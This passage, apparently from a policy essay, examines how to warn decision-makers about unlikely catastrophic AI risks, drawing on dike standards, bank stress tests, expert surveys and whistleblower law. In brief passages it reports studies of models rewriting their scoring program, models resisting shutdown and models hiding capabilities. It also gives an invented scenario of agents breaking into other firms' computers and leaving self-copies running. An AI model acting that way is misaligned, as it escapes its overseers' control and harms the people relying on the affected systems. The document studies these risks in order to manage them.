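| Resisting shutdown | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Awareness of its situation | 6 | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

The studies show why so many answers were "caution". In one, researchers trained models on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at, and some of the models then rewrote the program that scored them. This happened less than 1% of the time, after training that a company might never use, but further training did not eliminate it. In another, 16 models faced imminent shutdown and resisted it, but the scenario made a harmful act the only way for a model to protect its goal, so the models may have been treating it as a puzzle to solve.

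The rating system loses some information. "Learning the wrong goal" has the same rating as strategic deception, although only one study supports the former and the reviewers doubted that this study had measured the right thing. Readers therefore need the number of studies as well as the rating. The ratings also depend heavily on the judges, since strict judges would have called six of the eight properties speculative.

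Uuk and colleagues did not try to multiply these labels into a probability, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties combine. The labels grade only the evidence, so a scenario should give both a label and a probability for each step. *ai 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* describes an independent website that follows the forecasts in *AI 2027*. For each prediction, the site lists the evidence on both sides and what would change the verdict, which would also be useful in a scenario.

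### Fear, numbers and something to do

Frightening messages persuade people, but only modestly. In 2015 the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled studies with more than 27,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The average person who received a frightening message therefore scored higher than about 61% of the people who did not. The effect was 0.43 when the message also told people that they could do something about the danger, and 0.21 when it did not.

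Most of these studies were about people's own health, and a minister cannot deal with AI the way a smoker can deal with cigarettes. The finding is still consistent with Meyer, De Franco and Otto's work, which found that officials want to know whether a warning includes something they could do. Hoes and Gilardi's 2024 experiments showed that headlines about extinction raise people's concern about it, but did not compare messages with and without a proposed action.

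*AI 2027* contained no such proposal. In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group published a sequel that did, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Axios reports that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power more widely. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan depends on a verified agreement between the United States and China. The two countries' presidents could act on that, but most officials would need a smaller request.

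A scenario should express the risk with a number, not only with words such as "possible" and "likely", because readers interpret these words differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the analysts, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a senior official took the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In later experiments with statements from the United Nations climate panel, readers came closer to the intended meaning when a number appeared next to the phrase. For AI, the number should come with the range of other informed estimates, so that readers don't mistake it for a measurement.

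In his column *Worst Case Scenarios*, Peter Sandman (2004), an American risk communication consultant, recommends that people who issue warnings be as vivid as they like about how bad the outcome would be, but honest about how unlikely it is. A warning that gave a low probability is still sound if the disaster doesn't come, whereas a confident one, such as Smith Dharmasaroja's "for sure" in 1998, can look false.

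Sandman also describes a seesaw effect, in which ambivalent people tend to argue for whichever side the speaker neglects. When American factories had to tell their neighbours about the worst accident they could have, neighbours answered managers who stressed how unlikely it was by saying how terrible it would be. If managers dwelt on how many people it could kill, neighbours soon asked whether it wasn't very unlikely. These are a consultant's observations, not experimental results, and Sandman accepts that some people will find using this effect manipulative.

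His advice needs one change for AI. He assumes that everyone knows the worst case is improbable, but some researchers put the chance of extinction above 10%. They should not call it unlikely just to sound reasonable. It would be more honest to give their own figure and add that many forecasters give a far lower one.

### A warning rewritten

A typical warning reads, "AI could soon escape human control, with catastrophic consequences. Governments must act before it is too late." An official who reads this does not know what would happen, how likely it is or what to do now. The version below is for a national emergency planner and covers the next five years. It describes a bad case, not the expected one, and all its probabilities and costs are invented to show the form.

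A company gives thousands of AI agents a long research task. Some of them break into other firms' computers for more computing power and leave copies of themselves running there. The company switches off its own machines, but the copies on other firms' computers keep moving to new ones. To get rid of the copies, network operators have to disconnect large parts of their systems, and hospitals, payments and deliveries fail in several countries for weeks.

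| Step | Evidence | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents enter outside systems without permission | Happened during several companies' tests in 2026 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Copies keep running there | Two studies with opposite results | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Engineers cannot remove them quickly | No direct evidence | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Essential services fail in several countries | Ordinary malicious software has disrupted hospitals | 10% | 25% | 50% |
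| All four steps | | 0.05% | 1% | 10% |

The high estimate is 200 times the low one, but the planner can make some decisions anyway. Suppose the loss would be £20 billion. A regular exercise, with an agreed list of who may disconnect what, costs £500,000 over the five years and would reduce the loss by a tenth, or £2 billion. Under the cost-loss rule, it is worth buying at any probability above 0.025%, so even someone who accepts the low estimate should agree to it. A monitoring centre costs £40 million and would reduce the loss by a quarter, or £5 billion. Its threshold is 0.8%, so it is worth buying on the central estimate but not on the low one. The planner therefore needs to settle the experts' disagreement only to decide whether to buy the centre.

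The scenario should also list the evidence that would change these figures. Sandman suggests telling people which step of the ladder they have reached, as health officials can when bird flu first infects a person and later when it spreads between people. In the AI scenario, only the first step has happened. The planner should raise the estimate if copies survived outside a company's systems in a realistic test, and lower it if capable agents repeatedly failed to achieve this.

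People who fear extinction may object that this scenario is too mild, since the world recovers from it. The planner might prepare hospitals for an outage and do nothing to prevent one, much as British officials planned to cope with influenza deaths rather than to stop the disease. The scenario should include at least one measure that could stop the disaster at its first step, such as requiring companies to cut their agents off from outside networks during long tasks. That would reduce the risk of both recoverable and permanent disasters, and the planner would not have to believe that AI could cause extinction to ask for it.

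## Whose warnings are believed, and who is willing to give them?

An expert who warns of a disaster with a 1% chance of happening will probably look wrong, even if that estimate is correct. When nothing happens, people remember an alarmist who wanted to waste public money. Some experts therefore keep quiet, so officials never hear their warnings.

### Why people keep quiet about unlikely dangers

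*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies of this reluctance, with 5,342 participants. In the first, 397 Americans imagined they were experts who saw a 5% chance that an extremely dangerous virus would emerge within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine. If the virus emerged, it would kill millions of people without the vaccine, which would prevent all the harm. If the virus never emerged, the money would be wasted. The recommendation is easy to defend: even if the virus would kill only one million people, a 5% chance means 50,000 deaths on average, so the vaccine would cost $200,000 per life saved.

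Half of the participants would be named if they gave a warning, and the other half would be anonymous. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the named group and 5.25 in the anonymous group, while concern about blame averaged 4.12 and 2.90. Fear of blame made the named group less willing to warn, but they still leaned slightly towards doing so. Nobody's career was at stake, so the effect on a real expert could be larger or smaller.

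People are even more reluctant to warn of a disaster when it is unlikely. In another study, 539 Americans each imagined warning of a storm. One version of the storm was almost certain (99%) and would kill a million people, while the other would kill a hundred times as many but had only a 1% chance of happening. The expected number of deaths is about the same, but people were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to stay anonymous when the storm was unlikely. Elected local officials in the United States showed the same preference when the danger was a loss of revenue. So did 500 AI researchers, who worried more about criticism for warning of an unlikely, severe AI risk than for warning of a likely, moderate one, although the instructions described the two as equally important to prepare for.

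They have reason to worry. Caviola and colleagues found that people, including judges and lawyers, thought a warning less justified if the danger did not materialise.

This reluctance also distorts what officials hear. Suppose ten experts put a risk at 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 20 and 40%, and only those at 10% or above dare to speak. The median estimate is 4% among all ten but 20% among the three who speak. An official might mistake 20% for the experts' view, or might ignore the risk in the mistaken belief that only extremists worry about it.

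People were more willing to warn when others had already done so, so a few confident people can make warning safer for the rest. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public, and six of them withheld their names. Two years later, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The later statement was also easier to sign, because it asked the American government to support international work on ways to slow AI development, whereas the 2024 letter criticised the signatories' employers.

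Anonymity has a drawback that the first experiment left out. The researchers assured both groups that decision-makers would take them seriously, but real officials want to know who is warning them. A partial solution is to withhold the expert's name but publish their evidence, qualifications and type of employer. Warners who give their names can protect themselves by stating how likely the danger is. After a false alarm, participants blamed a warner less, and trusted them more, if the warner had stated the probability.

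### What makes a warner worth hearing?

Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism adviser who had warned about al-Qaeda before September 2001, wrote *Warnings* (2017) with R. P. Eddy about experts who were wrongly ignored. In a talk covered by MIT News in *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke said that people whose warnings are worth hearing are recognised experts in their field, work from data and are willing to explore the worst case. He said they also give their data to other experts and say "prove me wrong", and the other experts can't.

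These criteria would have helped van Veen, whose department had measurements that anyone could check. They would have counted against Smith Dharmasaroja, who had no formal training in seismology.

Clarke and Eddy drew their criteria from people who had proved right, but to know whether the criteria work, we also need to know how many people met them and were wrong. The American vaccine advisers of 1976, for example, were recognised experts with laboratory data who took the worst case seriously, but no pandemic came. In the earlier example of 10,000 threats, about 15% of alarms were true. If 80% of the people behind true alarms and 80% of the people behind false ones meet the criteria, checking them would not help an official tell true alarms from false ones. If only 40% of the people behind false alarms meet them, an alarm from someone who does is about 27% likely to be true. That would be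 a useful improvement, but nobody has measured these percentages.

The second half of the book is a fairer test, because Clarke and Eddy chose people whose warnings nobody could yet check. These people included the journalist Laurie Garrett, who warned about pandemics, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who warned about AI. Garrett's warning came true within three years, but pandemics recur every few decades, so this one success is weak evidence for the method.

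Clarke's own talk shows why the first criterion matters. He said the sea could rise 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075. Even to reach 6 metres by 2075, it would have to rise more than 10 centimetres a year, over twenty times the current rate. Clarke is an expert on security, not on ice sheets, so by his own standard his audience should have asked a specialist.

For warnings about AI, "prove me wrong" is too easy a test to pass. Engineers can check a warning about a dike by measuring the dike, but nobody can refute a forecast, gloomy or cheerful, about systems that do not exist yet. A better test is to ask warners what they would expect to see in the next year or two if they were wrong. Demanding recognised expertise is also a problem, because many of the people who know frontier AI best are paid to build it.

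### Is the danger a sales argument?

When a company says its product could overpower humanity, it also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Kayser-Bril finds it telling that the nuclear industry, which really could cause catastrophes, always played them down. He also notes that none of the executives who called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 observed one. He compares their behaviour with Elon Musk's promotion in 2013 of the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory. He believes Musk used it to undermine plans for high-speed rail in California. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai similarly describes Anthropic's warnings as part of a safety narrative that strengthens its market position.

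The usual reply is that insiders see the evidence first. They work with models before release and read the results of failed tests, so ignoring everyone with a financial interest would exclude many of the best-informed witnesses. Anthropic's chief executive adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has kept advocating regulation even though this leads people to accuse it of hype and of trying to capture the regulators.

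The comparison with nuclear power supports both sides. If companies normally hide dangers, one that admits them might be honest or might be trying a new kind of marketing. An official can allow for both possibilities. Suppose the official thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real, and that a company would warn of it 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it were not. The warning should then raise the official's estimate to about 14%, because even a warning that helps sales is weak evidence that the danger is real and no reason to think it is unreal.

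Commercial interest also cannot explain all the warnings. Turing and Wiener had no AI products to sell, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make current AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks.

Commercial interest may distort what companies say about the remedy more than what they say about the danger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei has to believe this, since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building frontier AI to set an example. That doesn't make Amodei wrong, but it does mean that an insider could be candid about the danger and still be too optimistic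 about how easily the company can control it. Officials who correct only for exaggerated danger would miss that bias.

### Warnings that cost something

A costly signal is an action that someone would be unlikely to take unless they meant what they said. If a reputation for caution is worth $1 billion to a company, it might spend up to that much on looking cautious without believing in any danger. Only a larger sacrifice would be good evidence of sincerity. Suppose a company would make such a sacrifice 30% of the time if the danger were real and 5% of the time if it were not. After seeing the sacrifice, the official who began with a 10% estimate of the danger being real should raise it to 40%.

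In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, by at least six weeks. Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned settings a thief would need to copy the model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

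*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Anthropic had made its stock market debut less than two weeks earlier, after an offering that raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). If the announcement caused the rise, shareholders did not see the delay as a costly signal. But one morning's trading can't establish the cause, because rumours of an encryption breakthrough at Anthropic had circulated over the weekend and the announcement covered more than the delay.

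Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they thought their model slightly underestimated the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. The forecasters were more impressed by Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. They estimated that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid progress.

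The estimate of two to three days measures how much the delay slows the danger, not how much it costs Anthropic or how much safer it makes the model. A company could lose a lot of money on a delay that protected nobody. It could also use six weeks to secure its weights, which would be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later. Moving staff may be a better signal. Nolan reports that Anthropic was transferring more than 100 people, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in earlier months.

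Past sacrifices are harder to judge, because they show conviction only to the extent that the people making them knew what they were giving up. In an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its first model for about six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, with "real commercial consequences". But nobody knew then how popular ChatGPT would become, so the company may have given up far more than it expected to.

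Individuals can send costly signals too. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back departing employees' shares. His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence that he was right.

### What do the experts disagree about?

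Officials who cannot tell which expert to trust can at least find out where the experts disagree. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and judged that the two arguments contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs. The disagreements were mainly about forecasts and causes, and rarely about present facts.

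The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks that AI will improve gradually and that people will develop countermeasures along the way. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that keeping a superintelligent system safe forever would be like writing the most complex software in history without a single bug. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, and they agree about what current systems can do. They disagree about how quickly capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

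Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and they may not give their real reasons in public. Still, if the finding is right, better reports on current models will not settle the argument unless they also help predict future ones. Officials should look in particular for evidence about recovery from failures, because companies can partly test that now.

### A survey of 272 experts

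One way to combine opinions is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. This removes some of the fear of speaking first. The vaccine advisers of 1976 had private estimates that none of them argued for at their meeting. In a Delphi study, they would have seen one another's estimates.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, but each expert estimated harm only for those they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carried on as before, and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions. The table gives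 the average probability of a catastrophe for five of the risks.

| Risk | As before | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing the wrong goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new precautions, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. Even with them, none fell below 5%.

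These numbers are alarming, but "catastrophic" covers outcomes of very different severity, such as more than a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage, so an AI-enabled cyberattack as expensive as Katrina would count. At $10 million per life, roughly the value American regulators use, a million deaths are a hundred times worse than a $100 billion loss. Someone who quotes the 21.5% as the chance of a million deaths is therefore misreading it.

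It would also be wrong to combine eighteen risks of 10% into an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, because that calculation assumes the risks are independent. The categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong in either of the first two rows. The researchers also did not ask for a combined figure.

The choice of experts probably pushed the estimates up. Some nominated themselves, and only 20% of the 826 people whom the researchers invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. Specialists also tend to worry more than others, and here they rated their own specialities. But they are also likely to know of problems that a generalist has never heard of.

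The survey is better evidence for comparisons than for absolute levels of risk. If the experts exaggerate every risk by a similar factor, they could still be right that precautions would roughly halve the largest ones. But the survey doesn't identify those precautions, because the researchers left "pragmatic" vague and each expert may have imagined a different policy.

### Forecasting tournaments and joint reports

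Forecasting tournaments, unlike surveys, check predictions against what happens. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran one with 169 people, a mix of experts and "superforecasters", the latter chosen for predicting short-term events unusually well. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

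This somewhat weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' much lower estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. Expecting slow progress was a reason to expect little danger this century, and that reason is now weaker. But a forecaster can misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right that people will keep control of it.

The tournament and Delphi estimates could both be right, because they concern catastrophes of different sizes. Forecasters in the tournaments put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, far below the figures in the table, but they were considering the deaths of about 800 million people. The Delphi study used a threshold of one million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. Before officials choose between two groups of experts, they should check that the groups answered the same question.

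In a joint scientific report, Bengio and more than 100 other experts reviewed the evidence and explained how a loss of control might happen. An official who wants to know what to test will learn more from that explanation than from an average probability. But a large group tends to agree on what its more cautious members can accept.

In 2007 the United Nations climate panel projected that sea level would rise by up to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. Its scientists had left out faster flow from the ice sheets because they did not know enough to estimate it. They said so, but many readers took 59 centimetres as the worst case. In 2013 the panel raised its upper figure for high emissions to 98 centimetres.

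Averages can also hide a minority view. Suppose nine experts put a risk at 0.5% and the tenth puts it at 30%. The median is 0.5% and the mean is about 3.5%, so a precaution worth buying only if the risk is above 2% is justified by the mean but not by the median. Officials can't choose between the two by formula. If the tenth expert is known for exaggeration, the median is safer, but if the tenth has seen a test result that the others haven't, officials should listen mainly to the tenth. Anyone who pools opinions should therefore publish all the estimates, along with the reasons for the highest and lowest.

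### What can employees safely report?

An expert who has seen a worrying test result may be bound to secrecy. Employees complained in the 2024 letter that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers they worried about were not yet illegal.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It bars developers of frontier AI from punishing or silencing certain employees who tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees are protected even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal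 channel for these reports and give employees who use it monthly updates on the response.

The protection is narrow. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who found the same evidence might have to rely on older laws. It does not cover telling the press. An employee who sees a 1% chance of disaster also cannot be sure that a court would call the danger "substantial", even though a 1% chance plainly matters if the disaster is large enough.

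In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and lets them go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities fail to act in time. But the report has to concern a breach of the law, and most staff at frontier developers work in the United States. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect US employees and contractors who report dangers from AI, including some dangers that don't involve a breach of the law.

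None of these laws can protect someone from looking foolish, which is what the participants in the experiments feared. An employer that is barred from dismissing a worried engineer can still stop inviting them to meetings, and colleagues may remember the warning long after forgetting how likely the engineer said the disaster was.

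## Which procedures make institutions plan for the worst case, and which could work for AI?

An engineer needs less courage to report a danger when someone else has a duty to respond. In 1946 van Veen's department had a list of weak dikes, but no national standard set how high dikes had to be, so his superiors broke no rule by setting the list aside. The Netherlands now has such a standard, and American regulators test large banks against a hypothetical recession every year. Procedures like these tend to bind institutions when someone must answer a warning, when everyone has agreed beforehand what evidence will trigger action, and when there is money to pay for that action.

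### How high should a dike be?

After the flood of 1953, the Dutch government appointed the Delta Committee to decide how to protect the country, and the committee asked the mathematician David van Dantzig to help choose the height of the dikes. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, van Dantzig (1956) proposed the height that minimizes the cost of building plus the expected cost of future floods. Unlike the cost-loss rule, this method can be used to decide how much protection to buy, as well as whether to buy it.

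Suppose engineers raise the dikes by *X* metres, at a cost of *k* per metre. The sea has a yearly chance *p*₀ of rising above the present dikes, and a flood would destroy property worth *V*. On Wemelsfelder's line, each extra metre divides the chance of a flood by the same factor, so the chance falls to *p*₀e⁻ᵃˣ, where *a* measures how steeply the line drops. The average loss is then *p*₀*V*e⁻ᵃˣ a year. To cover such losses indefinitely out of interest at a rate *r*, the state would have to set aside *p*₀*V*e⁻ᵃˣ/*r* today. The best *X* is the one that minimises

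*kX* + *p*₀*V*e⁻ᵃˣ/*r*,

which works out as

*X* = (1/*a*) × ln(*a* *p*₀*V*/*rk*).

The table applies this to some of van Dantzig's deliberately unfavourable values. The yearly chance of a flood is 0.38%, the property is worth 10 billion guilders, and a metre of dike costs 42 million. Each metre makes a flood about 13 times rarer (*a* = 2.6), and interest is 2% after subtracting the growth of wealth.

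| Extra height | Building cost (million guilders) | Reserve for future floods (million guilders) | Total (million guilders) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| 1 metre | 42 | 141 | 183 |
| 2 metres | 84 | 10 | 94 |
| 3 metres | 126 | 1 | 127 |

Raising the dikes by a second metre costs 42 million guilders and saves about 130 million, but a third metre would cost the same and save only 10 million. The total cost is lowest when the dikes are raised by about 1.8 metres, to 6.1 metres above the Dutch datum. Van Dantzig, who also allowed for the slow sinking of the land and tried other values, judged about 6 metres sufficiently safe.

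Several of these values were little better than guesses, as van Dantzig admitted in a section on "the doubtful constants". But the best height depends only on their logarithms, so doubling *V* adds 27 centimetres, and even a tenfold error in *p*₀ changes the height by less than a metre. Van Dantzig could find no scientific way to price human lives, and suggested multiplying *V* by some factor to account for them. He thought the responsible authorities, not scientists, should choose that factor.

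### What the committee told parliament

*How High is High Enough?* (Kruizinga and Lewis, 2018) shows from the committee's minutes and letters that it did not leave the choice to the authorities in this way. Van Dantzig and his colleague Koos Kriens wanted the country's economic heartland to withstand a sea level of 6 to 6.5 metres, which had a yearly chance of 1 in 125,000. Some members replied that nobody could know interest rates so far ahead, and that water briefly reaching the top of a dike would not always destroy everything behind it. Others thought it wrong to protect rich areas better than poor ones. By 1954 the committee was deadlocked.

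The committee settled on 5 metres, a height it said the sea had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding in any year. That height had already appeared in its minutes in April 1953, before the mathematicians began work. Kruizinga and Lewis conclude that the members' sense of what taxpayers would accept mattered far more than the science. One member argued that a plan for 7.5 metres would never be built, since a country gets "the water defences it deserves". The committee agreed to leave the uncertainty out of its reports and to sign them unanimously. It also kept the mathematicians' dissent out of the interim reports on which parliament based the Delta Law. During the debate, one member of parliament said that "science had spoken". The dissent appeared in the final report of 1960, two years after the law took effect.

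The committee had a respectable reason to compromise. Its chairman feared that an argument about methods would last until the public had forgotten the flood and no longer wanted to pay. The law passed, and the dams were built. The compromise may have been closer to van Dantzig's optimum than it looked. Jonkman, Stive and Vrijling (2005) explain in *New Orleans is a Lesson to the Dutch* that engineers had to keep the chance of failure during the 1-in-10,000-year storm to about 10%, which makes the chance of a flood about 1 in 100,000 a year.

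But members of parliament who thought that science had settled the height of the dikes had little reason to ask when it would need changing. Jonkman and colleagues found that the standards had stayed the same for 40 years while the value of the property behind the dikes grew sixfold. If building costs and interest rates had not changed, van Dantzig's formula would have given a height about 70 centimetres greater. Eijgenraam (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, judged that the legal standards rested on an incomplete and incorrect method of weighing costs. Van Dantzig's formula returned the dikes to the same flood probability after each investment, even if the land behind them had become more valuable.

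### Standards that trigger work

The Dutch replaced these standards in 2017. By 2050, nobody living behind the main defences should have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a flood each year, and places where a flood would do exceptional damage get more protection. Lanz's *Implementing new safety norms in the Netherlands* explains that each stretch of dike has two thresholds. The "limit value" is the legal minimum of protection, and the "signal value" is stricter. When a dike's protection falls to the signal value, the dike is still safe enough, but work needs to begin. The water authority can then apply for a subsidy that covers 90% of the cost. Authorities must check their main defences every twelve years and report to the minister, according to HHNK's *Assessing safety*.

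Under these rules, Van Veen's list would have gone to the minister routinely, and work could have started without agreement that a flood was coming.

The rules have not yet produced safe dikes everywhere. Authorities finished the first nationwide assessment in 2022, and most of the main defences still fall short of the new standards, according to the Delta Programme's *Delta Decision*. About 2,000 kilometres of dike may need work. Since 2014 the authorities have strengthened 219 kilometres or declared them safe, and they plan 887 more between 2025 and 2036, which would require more than three times the pace so far. The national government pays from a standing fund, according to the Delta Programme's *Delta Fund*. However, the programme expects its measures to cost about €38 billion by 2050 and has a budget of about €29 billion. In September 2026 the official in charge of the programme said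 water spending must at least double, from about 1% of national income to 2%, according to Dutch News' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026).

A trigger without enough money and labour therefore produces a queue. But everyone can see which dikes are in the queue, whereas the list in 1946 was secret.

### Testing banks against an invented recession

Each year the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, writes a scenario for a severe recession and calculates what large banks would lose in it. In the 2026 scenario, the banks would lose more than $708 billion but stay above their minimum capital, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Capital is the money a bank can lose before it can no longer repay its depositors and lenders. Normally, the more a bank would lose in the scenario, the more extra capital it has to hold, according to Emirates 24/7's *What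 are the Fed's bank stress tests and what's new this year?* (2026).

A bank has to hold the capital even if its bankers consider the recession scenario absurd. This avoids the problem with Newby-Clark's students, who wrote down their own worst-case scenarios and then ignored them.

Stress tests seem to change what banks do. Pliszka (2021), in *System-wide and banks' internal stress tests*, reviewed the research and found that tested banks raise their capital ratios and shift their lending to less risky borrowers. *Bank Stress Testing*, a study of the American tests, found that large trading banks increased their capital relative to other banks, with no evidence that lobbying softened the numerical part of the test. But safer lending also denies loans to some riskier borrowers who would have repaid them and used the money to build something useful.

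Regulators impose stress tests because banks have too little reason to run severe ones themselves. *What we can learn from stress testing for AI regulation*, a forum post, describes a model in which banks' contracts account for the harm their failure would do to direct partners, but not to banks further along the chain of contracts. An AI developer is in a similar position, since most of the people a catastrophe would hurt have no contract with the developer.

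The severity of a stress test depends on the assumptions its designers choose. In the 2026 test, the banks' combined capital ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.8 the year before. The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test* (2026) attributes the smaller fall to the scenario's interest-rate assumption rather than to safer loans. The Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables* support this explanation, showing that changes in interest income improved the result by 0.5 points while changes in loan losses worsened it by 0.2. Without the extra interest income, the fall would have been 2.1 points.

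Regulators can also run a stress test without acting on the results. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve voted to keep existing capital requirements until 2027 while it considered public comments on its models, so the 2026 test did not change any bank's requirement.

### Red teams and wider scenarios

A red team is a group appointed to challenge a plan or look for ways it could fail. In 2002 the American armed forces ran a large war game called Millennium Challenge, in which a retired general, Paul Van Riper, commanded the red team, which played the enemy. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger so that nobody could intercept them, then attacked with missiles and small boats and sank 16 American warships. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next, because thousands of people still had exercises to complete. But the red team had found a serious weakness, and nobody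 had to address it before the game continued.

A red team may also be less useful than a colleague who really disagrees, because people can dismiss an appointed critic as just doing a job. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported that groups had more original ideas when they faced a sincere dissenter than when someone played devil's advocate.

AI companies use red teams to look for dangerous behaviour before they release a model. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) points out that testers can find only the dangers they think of, and that a model might conceal what it can do. The paper also cites a 2024 exercise in which RAND, an American research organisation, had teams play terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to the quality of the plans. This was useful evidence about the models of the time,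 but companies have since replaced them.

In Britain, the Covid-19 Inquiry recommended red teams from outside the civil service and a wider range of scenarios to replace the single worst case. The government had already begun to change its scenarios. In the 2023 public risk register, officials described a pandemic of an unspecified respiratory disease instead of influenza, though they still gave it one headline figure of up to 840,000 deaths. In autumn 2025 they held a national exercise, Pegasus, that began with the emergence of a new disease and went on to containment, whereas Exercise Cygnus in 2016 had begun in the seventh week of the response.

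No new pandemic has tested these reforms, so nobody knows how much they have helped. Their value depends on what departments buy as a result. For example, a laboratory network that can test for any new virus would help in every respiratory scenario, while a stock of influenza drugs would help only in an influenza pandemic. The register does not require departments to buy either.

### Dark speculation

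Dutch engineers had records of storms and bank regulators have records of recessions, but there is no such record of AI catastrophes. Carpenter and colleagues propose "dark speculation," in which one group imagines catastrophes and another quantifies them.

1. An agency writes a detailed story of one catastrophe, setting out who does what, in what order and with what result. The agency could be a government body, an insurer or a non-profit.
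2. A separate group of underwriters, the specialists who price insurance, estimates how likely the event is in a given period and how large the losses would be.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters revise their estimates for any catastrophes that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the imagined and the observed risks into one estimate.
5. The agency publishes the story and the estimates for decision-makers to use.
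6. It writes a new story, and the process starts again.

Under an American law, the Treasury can ask insurers to estimate their losses from a terrorist attack that has never happened. One request described a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the time of day and the direction of the wind. Insurers had to estimate the damage to property, the cost of interrupted business and the medical claims of workers in the area. The Treasury did not ask how likely the attack was. The precedent shows that underwriters can estimate the size of an imaginary loss, but it is little evidence that they can estimate its probability, which is the harder part for AI.

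To combine the estimates, Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model. If *N*(*t*) catastrophes happen in *t* years, and the *i*th one causes a loss *Z*ᵢ, the total loss is

*X*(*t*) = Σ *Z*ᵢ, summed from *i* = 1 to *N*(*t*).

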